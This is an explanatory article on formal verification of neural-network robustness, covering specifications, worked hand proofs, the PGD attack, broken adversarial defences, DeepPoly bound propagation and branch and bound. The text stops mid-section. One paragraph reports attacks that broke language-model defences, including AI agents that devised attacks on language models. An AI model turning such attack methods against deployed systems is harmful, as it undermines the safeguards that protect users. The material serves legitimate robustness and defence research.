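# Formal Verification of Neural Network Robustness: The Goals and Applications of Automated, Scalable Analysis

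## What is proved, and about what kind of network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network behaves as required on every input in a given set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise objects in photographs, to detect malicious software and, in prototypes, to decide which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof covers the whole set, which may be infinite. A program that searches for such a proof is called a verifier.

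Neural network verification aims to prove that a network always does, or never does, something specific on a stated set of inputs. A proof that an image classifier is simply "correct" is out of reach because it would need an exact definition of what the network should recognise, such as a cat. As Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, people train networks for such tasks because they cannot write that definition down. Some ordinary programs can be proved correct because their task can be defined exactly. The book starts with an example from 1949, when Alan Turing published a proof that a short routine computes the factorial of its input.

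### Layers, scores and adversarial examples

Most of the networks in this field are feedforward networks, which take a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and pass it through a series of layers to produce another list of numbers. Each layer first applies an affine map, in which every neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own constants, called weights, and adds up the results along with another constant, called the bias. The layer then applies an activation function to each sum. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. With the weights in a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, the layer computes ReLU(W·x + b) for an input vector x. The last layer often has no ReLU.

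*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues) gives an example of a layer with two neurons and the input (2, 3, 1). The first neuron has weights (1, 0, 2) and bias −1, so its sum is 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The second has weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0, so its sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. The first neuron is called active on this input, and the second inactive.

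Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the picture instead of giving each pixel its own weights. A convolutional layer can still be written as an ordinary affine map followed by ReLUs, as Gehr and colleagues do, using a large matrix that repeats the same few weights. Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU, and several verifiers accept those too. The ReLU is the easiest to explain because it consists of two straight pieces.

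A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Many classifiers end with softmax, a function that converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a verifier can ignore it when checking which label has the highest score.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect for image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the small change to an image that most increased the network's error, and found changes that altered the label but that a person can hardly see. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives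 the example of a classifier that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

### Specifications

Proving that a network has no adversarial examples near a given image requires defining "near" and "wrong output". A specification does this with a pair of sets, (X, C), where X is the input region over which the property must hold and C is the set of acceptable outputs. A network f satisfies the specification if f(x) lies in C for every x in X. A counterexample is an x in X for which f(x) falls outside C.

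Local robustness is the most studied specification. It concerns the inputs near a chosen one, such as a photograph that the network labels "panda". Let X be the region containing every input that differs from the chosen one by at most ε, the radius, in each number. Let C contain every list of scores in which "panda" has the highest score. If the specification holds, no change within that radius can alter the label. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines the property with the true label instead of the network's label, which makes a difference only when the network mislabels the chosen input.

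Different concerns call for different input regions. Singh's *Safe and Robust Deep Learning* lists rotations of an image and noise added to a recording. Gehr and colleagues let each bright pixel of a handwritten digit become brighter independently of the others. In one of their images, 84 pixels could change, which gives more than 10^1154 different images even at a computer's finite precision, too many to run the network on each one.

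C need not concern labels. Albarghouthi gives an example from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which a network scores each possible manoeuvre and the one with the lowest score is chosen. X contains the situations in which the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while one's own aircraft is fast. C requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500, which, read literally, does not require that score to be the lowest.

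A proof shows only that the network meets its specification for inputs in X. A network can meet the specification and still be useless. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "panda" is locally robust around every picture of a panda, at every radius.

### One proof by hand

For a network with no hidden layers a person can do the verification on paper. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, and two labels, A and B, with the scores

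- score of A = 3x1 + x2
- score of B = x1 + 2x2

The difference between them, 2x1 − x2, is the margin, and the answer is A whenever it is positive. At the point (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

Now let each input change by at most ε. The most damaging change lowers x1 by ε, which reduces the difference by 2ε, and raises x2 by ε, which reduces it by another ε. No permitted change can reduce the difference by more than 3ε, so the label stays the same as long as 0.8 − 3ε is positive, that is, for every ε below 0.8/3 (about 0.267). This proves local robustness for infinitely many inputs. The limit is also exact. At ε = 0.3, for example, the region contains the point (0.3, 0.7), where the difference is −0.1 and the answer is B.

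By the same reasoning, the largest possible loss for any number of inputs is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. For an image of 784 pixels with weights of about 0.1 each, changing each pixel by only 0.01 can move the difference by 0.78, so many changes too small to notice add up to a large one. This fits the explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which attributes adversarial examples mainly to the linear nature of networks.

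A hidden layer of ReLUs spoils the method. In the linear example x2 has the same effect on the difference everywhere, so the worst case can be read off the weights. Suppose instead that the network has three hidden neurons and that the difference is

2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 5·ReLU(x2 − 0.5).

At (0.6, 0.4) the third neuron is inactive, the margin is still 0.8, and very small changes have the same effect as before. But changing each input by 0.2, to (0.4, 0.6), activates the third neuron and flips the label, because the difference becomes 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.3. Looking only at the behaviour around (0.6, 0.4) would again give a safe limit of 0.267, which is too large.

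Treating the two cases separately gives the correct limit, because within each case everything is linear and the paper method works again. When x2 is at most 0.5, the third neuron contributes nothing, and the difference stays positive for every radius up to 0.35. Once x2 passes 0.5, each further increase in x2 lowers the difference by six times as much, and the lowest value in the region is 1.3 − 8ε. So the label is safe for ε below 0.1625.

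Verification is hard because there can be so many cases to check. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with n of them may split into 2^n linear problems, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. The ACAS Xu networks they studied have 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Many combinations never occur within a small region, and a good verifier exploits this. In the example above, two of the three neurons stay active throughout, which leaves two cases out of eight. But Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

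### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier can avoid the case explosion by computing an over-approximation instead of the exact set of outputs. An over-approximation contains every value the network can produce, and possibly others. If all of it lies inside C, then so do all the real outputs, and the property holds. If part of it lies outside C, the test is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the values in that part.

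In the linear example, the label is safe at ε = 0.2, but a program that bounds the two scores separately can't prove it. The program correctly finds that the score of A lies between 1.4 and 3.0 and the score of B between 0.8 and 2.0. These ranges overlap, so they don't rule out B scoring 2.0 while A scores 1.4. No input produces both of those scores, because A is lowest when both inputs are low and B is highest when both are high. Bounding the difference between the scores directly takes this connection into account and proves that the label is safe.

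A verifier can therefore return three answers. "Proved" means that the specification holds. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that the verifier could neither prove nor refute the specification. *FAME* (2026), which uses verifiers to check explanations of a network's decisions, calls this last answer "don't know", because the property may well be true but the bounds are too loose to show it.

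A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound. A verifier that relies on a single over-approximation is sound but incomplete. One that works through all the cases can be complete, but this takes more time, and it will still return "unknown" if its time runs out first.

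### What "automated" means

Turing wrote the factorial proof. The user of a neural network verifier writes none. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe what the field's annual contest hands to each competing program: a file with the network, a file with the specification, and a time limit. The specification file describes what a counterexample would look like, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. For the linear example with ε = 0.2 the essential lines would be these, with X0 and X1 for the inputs and Y0 and Y1 for the scores of A and B:

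```
(assert (and (<= 0.4 X0) (<= X0 0.8)))
(assert (and (<= 0.2 X1) (<= X1 0.6)))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The first two lines give the region to search, and the third gives what to search for, an input on which B scores at least as high as A. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the current definition of this specification language, that the network is kept in its own file so that the verifier can examine the exact file that will run in the finished product, not a translation of it. People still have to choose X and C.

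In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella made what they believed to be the first attempt of this kind in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network had six inputs (the joint angles of an industrial robot arm), three hidden neurons with a smooth activation function, and one output, the position of the arm's tip along one axis. In the training data, the position stayed within 0.35 metres of the centre. The verifier proved that the output always stays within 0.575 metres of the centre and found an input that takes it beyond 0.55. The network's error was about 0.024 metres by the usual statistical measure, which its designers would have considered very satisfactory.

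In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to handle ReLUs. They used it to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Earlier tools had been limited to networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. A year later, Gehr and colleagues introduced AI2, a verifier that passes over-approximated sets of inputs through a network's layers and can analyze convolutional image classifiers.

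Researchers now use such verifiers in four ways. A verifier can prove that a region of inputs contains no adversarial examples after attacks on a classifier have failed to find one there. It can supply part of the evidence that a machine partly controlled by a network, such as an aircraft or a robot, is safe. It can help find a short, readable rule that a network has learned, when nobody knows the rule in advance, and prove that it holds. Engineers choosing between networks or training methods can also compare how much a verifier can prove about each.

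## Why a proof says more than a failed search for adversarial examples

Most researchers test a classifier's robustness by attacking it. They fix a radius, run a program that looks for an adversarial example within that radius of each test image, and report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly, called the accuracy under attack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 robust image classifiers, papers that introduce such a model normally report its accuracy on unaltered images and its accuracy under a standard attack.

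High accuracy under attack means that a search for adversarial examples mostly failed, either because there were few to find or because the program searched in the wrong places. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) complain that the field's usual test doesn't distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack, since both produce high accuracy. The argument for proofs is that more searching never fully removes this doubt, because the region of allowed inputs is too large to enumerate, every attack covers only a small part of it, and later attackers search better than earlier ones.

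### A region too large to search

The earlier figure of 10^1154 variants of one brightened digit, from Gehr and colleagues, counts every value that a 64-bit number can hold. Testing every image is still infeasible with only the 256 brightness levels that image files usually store. At a radius of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, each pixel of a 784-pixel digit can take at least 26 of those levels, which makes more than 10^1100 images. A computer that had tested a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36.

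An attack tests only some of the inputs in a region. Suppose it picked them at random, and counterexamples filled a fraction p of the region. Then N independent tries would all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a billion, a million tries will all miss 99.9% of the time, even though the network is unsafe. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) formalizes this point and states what would make the inference valid. To conclude from a failed search that a region is safe, one must either assume that any counterexamples fill at least some known share of it or show that the search was exhaustive. There is no general reason to believe that assumption, and a verifier doesn't need it.

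### Projected gradient descent

Real attacks do far better than random guessing because they use the gradient of the network's error. This gradient has one number per pixel, positive if brightening that pixel slightly would increase the error and negative if it would reduce it. An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the picture, much as training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

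The best-known attack of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point in the region around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the error at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the error.
4. If a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, or outside the range of valid brightness, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
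5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then check whether the network mislabels the result.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, write one round of the loop as

x_next = P(x + α · sign(∇L(f(x), y)))

where y is the true label, L the error, ∇L its gradient, α the step size and P the projection. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so all pixels move by the same amount.

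PGD takes four steps to find an adversarial example for the three-neuron network from the previous section, whose margin is 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 5·ReLU(x2 − 0.5). It starts at (0.6, 0.4), with ε = 0.2, and each step lowers x1 and raises x2 by 0.05. The margin falls from 0.8 to 0.65, 0.5, 0.1 and then −0.3 at (0.4, 0.6), the adversarial example already found by hand.

It is easy to construct a network on which projected gradient descent (PGD) misses a counterexample. Take a single input x and the margin ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.6). At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.5, and with ε = 0.2 the region runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The margin falls to the left of 0.5, so PGD moves left until it reaches the edge at 0.3, where the margin is still 0.3, and stays there. To the right of 0.6 the margin drops steeply and becomes negative above about 0.667, so every x from there to 0.7 is a counterexample. Treating the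 two sides of 0.6 as separate cases, as in the proof by hand, finds these counterexamples immediately.

Random starting points help here. One start in four lands to the right of 0.6 and succeeds, so ten starts would all fail only about 6% of the time. But this calculation requires knowing how the network behaves across the whole region, and someone testing a real network doesn't know that.

### The record of broken defences

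A defence can also make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. If a program rounds each pixel before passing it to the network, most tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. An attacker who knows about the rounding can work around it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. Stopping existing attacks is a much weaker achievement, since their designers had only earlier defences to test them on. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, treats stopping existing attacks as necessary but not sufficient.

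Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the early cases. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients, and they circumvented all seven. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by March 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

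These counts do not give a failure rate for defences in general, because the papers examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) were not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues chose them from three top conferences, each to illustrate a distinct idea. They were criticising the quality of the original tests, and took care not to claim that the ideas behind the broken defences had no merit. Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network the right labels for them, still resists adaptive attacks, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* acknowledges, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The record does show that a defence's survival of its designers' own attacks, even after peer review, has often been very weak evidence of robustness.

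One response was to standardise the test with AutoAttack, which runs a fixed sequence of four attacks and has no settings for a defender to choose badly. When its designers applied it to existing models, many of the reported robustness figures fell considerably, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). AutoAttack has since become the default test. But a fixed test can also become outdated, and two evaluations from 2026 show by how much.

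Yu and colleagues examined a defence that gives the network a spare "dummy" label for each real one. Training steers attacked images into the dummy label, which the system then converts back into the correct one. AutoAttack searches only for changes that move an image out of its true label, and these tend to move it into the dummy label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the defence had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, but 29.52% under an attack designed to account for the dummy labels.

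The other evaluation tested defences that use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to clean a picture before classifying it. Computing exact gradients through the many cleaning steps takes a great deal of memory, so earlier testers had approximated them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) introduced a way to compute them exactly. One such defence had a published accuracy under attack of 70.64%, but the new evaluation measured 42.75% for the same defence.

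The same thing has happened with language models, where attackers alter text instead of pixels. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke all 12 recent defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, which is a good reason to expect today's accuracies under attack to keep falling.

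### Closing in from both sides

An image's safe radius is the largest radius up to which it stays locally robust. Attacks and proofs bound this radius from opposite sides, so they are more useful together than apart. A counterexample at distance d shows that the safe radius is below d, while a proof at radius r shows that it is at least r. For the three-neuron network, the counterexample at (0.4, 0.6) shows that the safe radius is below 0.2, and a proof at 0.15 would show that it is at least 0.15. The exact value, from the earlier case-by-case calculation, is 0.1625.

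The same reasoning works for counts of images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves locally robust. For any one network, set of images and radius,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example in the region. It lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both of these figures for each network, and notes that accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy. This depends on the verifier being sound, which researchers check partly by planting counterexamples that attacks miss, as a later section describes.

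In a hypothetical test, a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 images. An attack breaks 30 of the 90, so accuracy under attack is 60%. A verifier proves robustness for 45 of the remaining 60 and returns "unknown" for the other 15, so the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. If a better attack breaks one of those 15, the upper bound drops to 59%, and if a better verifier proves one robust, the lower bound rises to 46%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports such images in its experiments, which its verifier could not certify and PGD could not break.

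New attacks can therefore only lower accuracy under attack, as they did for the dummy-label defence, which fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. Certified accuracy can only rise as verification methods improve, because a sound proof for 45 of the images in 2026 will still hold against any attack invented in 2027.

Certified accuracy has a weakness that mirrors the one Scionis and colleagues found in attacks. A low figure may reflect a fragile network or merely loose bounds. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared bounds from several incomplete verifiers with the exact safe radius on small digit classifiers. Even the best bound was less than half the true value. A network robust at radius 0.1 would have been proved robust only up to about 0.05.

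### How far attacks fall short

A complete verifier can find the exact answer on a small enough network, so researchers can also use it to measure how good attacks are. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, with a network of fewer than 100 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of ten test images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran a strong gradient-based attack to find a nearby image that received that label. They then used Reluplex, the complete verifier from 2017, to check whether a closer one existed, and kept halving the range of possible distances until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

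Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches before running out of time. In those 38, the nearest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack had found. That average is respectable for the attack, but in many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer. As in the one-input example, the attack missed it because the slope at the starting image led away from it. Taking a few random steps first did not help much.

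Carlini, Katz and colleagues also repeated the measurements on a copy of the network that had undergone adversarial training. On the 35 searches that finished for both copies, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because the verifier had proved that no closer examples exist, this gain holds against every future attack on those images and networks, which a failed attack could not have shown. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the training had made the network easier to fool.

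Tjeng and colleagues counted images instead of measuring distances, using their complete verifier on the MNIST test set. They compared the share of images for which PGD found an input that the network misclassifies with the exact share for which such an input exists in the region. The results below are for four small convolutional networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, one trained for each radius. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes images that the network mislabels even without a perturbation and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images that PGD failed to break.

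| Radius | Wrong with no attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong in the worst case | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD's overall figure is nearly right at the smallest radius, but at the largest it puts robust accuracy at about 61% when the true figure is 51%. The two experiments are consistent, because an attack that modestly overestimates distances will mainly miss images whose nearest adversarial example lies just inside the radius, and Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's misses do cluster there. A tester today would run something stronger than one version of PGD, which would narrow these gaps. It is hard to say how much would remain on a large network, since nobody has exact answers to compare with.

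The more recent *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) measures how bad the worst case is, as well as whether it changes the label. Its verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin in a region and tightens them. The lower bound comes from bound propagation, which limits each neuron's value layer by layer. The upper bound comes from an optimiser that represents every ReLU exactly and finds actual inputs with low margins, since the true minimum can't be higher than the margin of any input found. The verifier stops when the lower bound rises above zero (robustness proved), the upper bound falls below zero (robustness refuted), or the two nearly meet.

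Li and colleagues compared this optimiser with PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. At a radius of 0.03, the margins that PGD found were on average 0.204 above the true minimum, and the optimiser's were 0.003 above it. At a radius of 0.01, the gaps were 0.17 for PGD and 0.0005 for the optimiser. They counted PGD's result only where it found a counterexample, which happened for 42 of the images at the larger radius. The gap therefore measures how far PGD understated the damage even when it succeeded, not how many counterexamples it missed. The network is tiny by current standards and classifies only about 57% of unaltered images correctly.

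### Objections to relying on proofs

A proof covers one region around one input. Proving robustness for every image in a test set leaves all other images unproved, and a proof that limits the change to each pixel doesn't cover a rotated picture. Tjeng and colleagues conceded that they had no good definition of the changes a person would overlook, and Carlini, Katz and colleagues conceded that they did not know how to choose representative test images. These limits don't favour attacks over proofs, because attacks normally use the same images and the same radius. Scionis and colleagues found that varying the radius in the standard AutoAttack test moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking. Whether regions of this shape matter in practice is a separate question about how to write specifications.

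The choice of images can matter more than the choice of radius. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of a CIFAR-10 training set, choosing images that seemed to lie close to the boundary between two labels, and then applied adversarial training as usual. An attack with changes of up to 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary images that the network classified correctly. On the mislabeled images whose wrong label the network had learned, the attack restored the original label 91.10% of the time. These images were designed to be weak points, so the 91.10% rate does not carry over to natural photographs, but the average over ordinary images did not reveal them. Certified accuracy is also an average and could hide weak points too, but each proof behind it applies to a particular image, so a user can see which images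 have one.

Another objection is that many users don't need a guarantee. If a camera sometimes produces grainy pictures, it may be enough to know that grain rarely changes the label, and sampling can establish that. If 3,000 independent random disturbances cause no error, the error rate for disturbances of that kind is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Sampling is often the right tool and puts few limits on network size, but its results apply only to the distribution that the tester sampled from. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a statistical method for checking whether a compiler has changed a network's answers, states that a positive verdict permits rare violations and doesn't imply worst-case robustness. An attacker who can find a single bad input can use it every time, even if random sampling would produce an error only once in a billion tries. The objection therefore holds for accidental disturbances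 where rare errors are tolerable, but not for attacks or for uses where even one error would be intolerable.

The practical objection to proofs is that they take much longer to compute than attacks. PGD took about 0.002 seconds per image in the tests by Li and colleagues, and a successful attack yields an example that an engineer can inspect, reproduce and add to the training data. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors to settle a whole test set for one small network, and Reluplex, on an even smaller one, left more than half of its searches unfinished. Attacks are the better first choice for finding faults, and a counterexample shows that the network fails on an image as conclusively as a proof would show that it is robust there. Still, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image that PGD broke, and for others that PGD did not.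 When an attack fails, more searching can never prove that no adversarial example exists. It therefore makes sense to attack first and use the verifier only on the images that survive. In the invented test, this spares the verifier 40 of the 100 images, because the network misclassifies 10 without any attack and the attack breaks another 30.

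## How an automatic verifier proves a property

Most verifiers combine two techniques. They bound what a network can output over a whole region of inputs at once, and where the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split it into cases and bound each case separately. A network with two inputs and four ReLUs is large enough to show both. It comes from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, who introduced the verifier DeepPoly. The inputs x1 and x2 can each take any value from −1 to 1, and the network computes

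```
x3  = x1 + x2          x4  = x1 − x2
x5  = ReLU(x3)         x6  = ReLU(x4)
x7  = x5 + x6          x8  = x5 − x6
x9  = ReLU(x7)         x10 = ReLU(x8)
x11 = x9 + x10 + 1     x12 = x10
```

The outputs x11 and x12 are the scores of two labels. The task is to prove that x11 is greater than x12 for every allowed input, so that the label never changes.

### Intervals

The simplest form of bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest value for each neuron from the limits of the layer before. The highest value of a sum combines the highest value of each term that has a positive weight with the lowest value of each term that has a negative one, and the lowest value does the reverse. A ReLU raises any negative limit to 0. Singh gives these intervals for the toy network:

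| x3, x4 | x5, x6 | x7 | x8 | x9 | x10 | x11 | x12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−2, 2] | [0, 4] | [0, 2] | [1, 7] | [0, 2] |

Since x11 might be as low as 1 and x12 as high as 2, the intervals show only that the difference is at least −1, so the proof fails even though the property is true.

As in the earlier linear example, the intervals don't capture how the scores depend on each other. The score x11 can equal 1 only when x10 is 0, and x12 can equal 2 only when x10 is 2, so no input produces both. Similarly, x7 can't reach its limit of 4, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both have to equal 2, which would require x2 to be both 1 and −1.

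### Substituting backwards

A verifier can avoid part of this loss by working with formulas for as long as possible and putting in numbers only at the end. It starts from the quantity in the specification and replaces each neuron with its definition:

x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1

Since x9 is the output of a ReLU, it is never negative, so the difference is at least 1 and the property holds. The interval for x9 is the same as before, but the proof now succeeds because x10 cancels before the verifier substitutes any numbers. Tighter limits on the two scores would not have helped. DeepPoly's own limits for x11 are 1 and 5.5 instead of 1 and 7, and subtracting the limits of x12 from those still gives a lower limit of −1.

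In this proof, the neuron whose input could be positive or negative happened to cancel out. Usually the verifier has to continue substituting through the ReLUs, and a ReLU with such an input has no single linear formula to substitute.

### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

Suppose a verifier has already shown that the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, and let y be the output. If l is at least 0, then y = x throughout the range, and if u is at most 0, then y = 0. Neither case loses anything. When l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier replaces the exact function with linear inequalities:

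- above: y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)
- below: y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The three lines enclose a triangle that contains the whole graph between l and u, plus some points that no input can produce. Replacing an exact function with a larger region with linear bounds is called a linear relaxation.

A second property of the toy network shows the relaxation at work. The task now is to prove that x7 never exceeds 2.5. Intervals give a limit of 4. Both x3 and x4 have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line gives x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1. Substituting backwards,

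x7 = x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5·(x3 + x4) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The two opposite uses of x2 cancel, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3. The true maximum is 2, and the remaining error of 1 comes entirely from the gap between the upper lines and the ReLUs. The property is true, but a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

Keeping both lower lines would describe each ReLU more precisely, but the number of lower bounds would grow exponentially. With two lower lines each for x5 and x6, x7 would have four possible lower bounds, and a neuron that adds up p such terms would have 2^p. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line for each ReLU, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. It uses y ≥ 0 when u is no larger than −l, and y ≥ x otherwise.

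### Shapes that contain every possible value

Intervals and DeepPoly's lines are both examples of abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed for analysing ordinary programs. The designer of an analysis picks an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes that a computer can store compactly. For each operation in the network, the designer then supplies a rule that takes a shape containing every possible value before the operation and returns one containing every possible value after it. If each rule is sound, the analysis of the whole network is sound too. More flexible shapes fit the real values more closely but take longer to compute with.

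Gehr and colleagues compare three families of shapes that can enclose the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them, which is one interval per coordinate, contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. A zonotope, which is a flat-sided shape symmetric about its centre (such as a parallelogram), contains seven. A polyhedron, which can have any number of flat sides at any angles, contains five.

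The differences matter as soon as a layer combines the coordinates. For example, a layer might compute 2·x1 − x2, and the property might require the result to be at least −2. On the four points, the result never falls below −1. Its minimum over the box is −3, at the corner (0, 3), so the box cannot prove the property. The minimum is −2 over the zonotope and −1 over the polyhedron, so both can prove it.

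A zonotope cannot match the triangle around a ReLU, because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre and a triangle is not. For a ReLU with l = −2 and u = 2, the natural replacement is the strip between the parallel lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 1. On the toy network, these strips put x7 between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches DeepPoly's, but the lower one is worse than the 0 that plain intervals give. AI2, the verifier of Gehr and colleagues, instead cuts the zonotope where the ReLU bends, handles the two parts separately and encloses the results in a new zonotope. It can also carry several zonotopes through the network at once, which allowed it to prove stronger properties than it could with a single one. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced zonotope rules designed specifically for neural networks, including rules for smooth activation functions.

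General polyhedra are more precise still, but the computation needed to pass one through a ReLU can grow exponentially. DeepPoly compromises by giving each neuron exactly two linear formulas, an upper bound and a lower bound, and two numerical limits. Processing a ReLU then takes constant time. The slowest step is substituting backwards to find a neuron's limits, which takes time proportional to the number of layers multiplied by the square of the widest layer's size. The calculations for different neurons in a layer are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can do them in parallel.

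In practice, much of the running time goes into bookkeeping. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so most coefficients in its formulas are zero, and a fast program must work out which ones it can skip. This depends only on the network's layout, not its weights, but existing programs work it out again in every run, leaving the GPU idle. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that does this work once for each layout and generates a specialised program that a user can run again with other weights and input regions. Scepter ran eight kinds of analysis on GPUs between 11.9 and 44.4 times as fast as Neuton, the system it builds on. For DeepPoly, it was 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library underneath the verifier α,β-CROWN. In exact arithmetic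 it computes the same bounds as before, so the limit on x7 in the toy network would still be 3.

### Branch and bound

To get below 3, a verifier can split the question into cases in which some of the ReLUs are no longer unstable. Take the sign of x3 first:

- If x3 < 0, then x5 = 0 and x7 = x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1 ≤ 2. This case is finished.
- If x3 ≥ 0, then x5 = x3, and x7 ≤ x3 + 0.5·x4 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3. This is no better than before, because x6 is still relaxed.

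Only the unfinished case needs another split, on the sign of x4:

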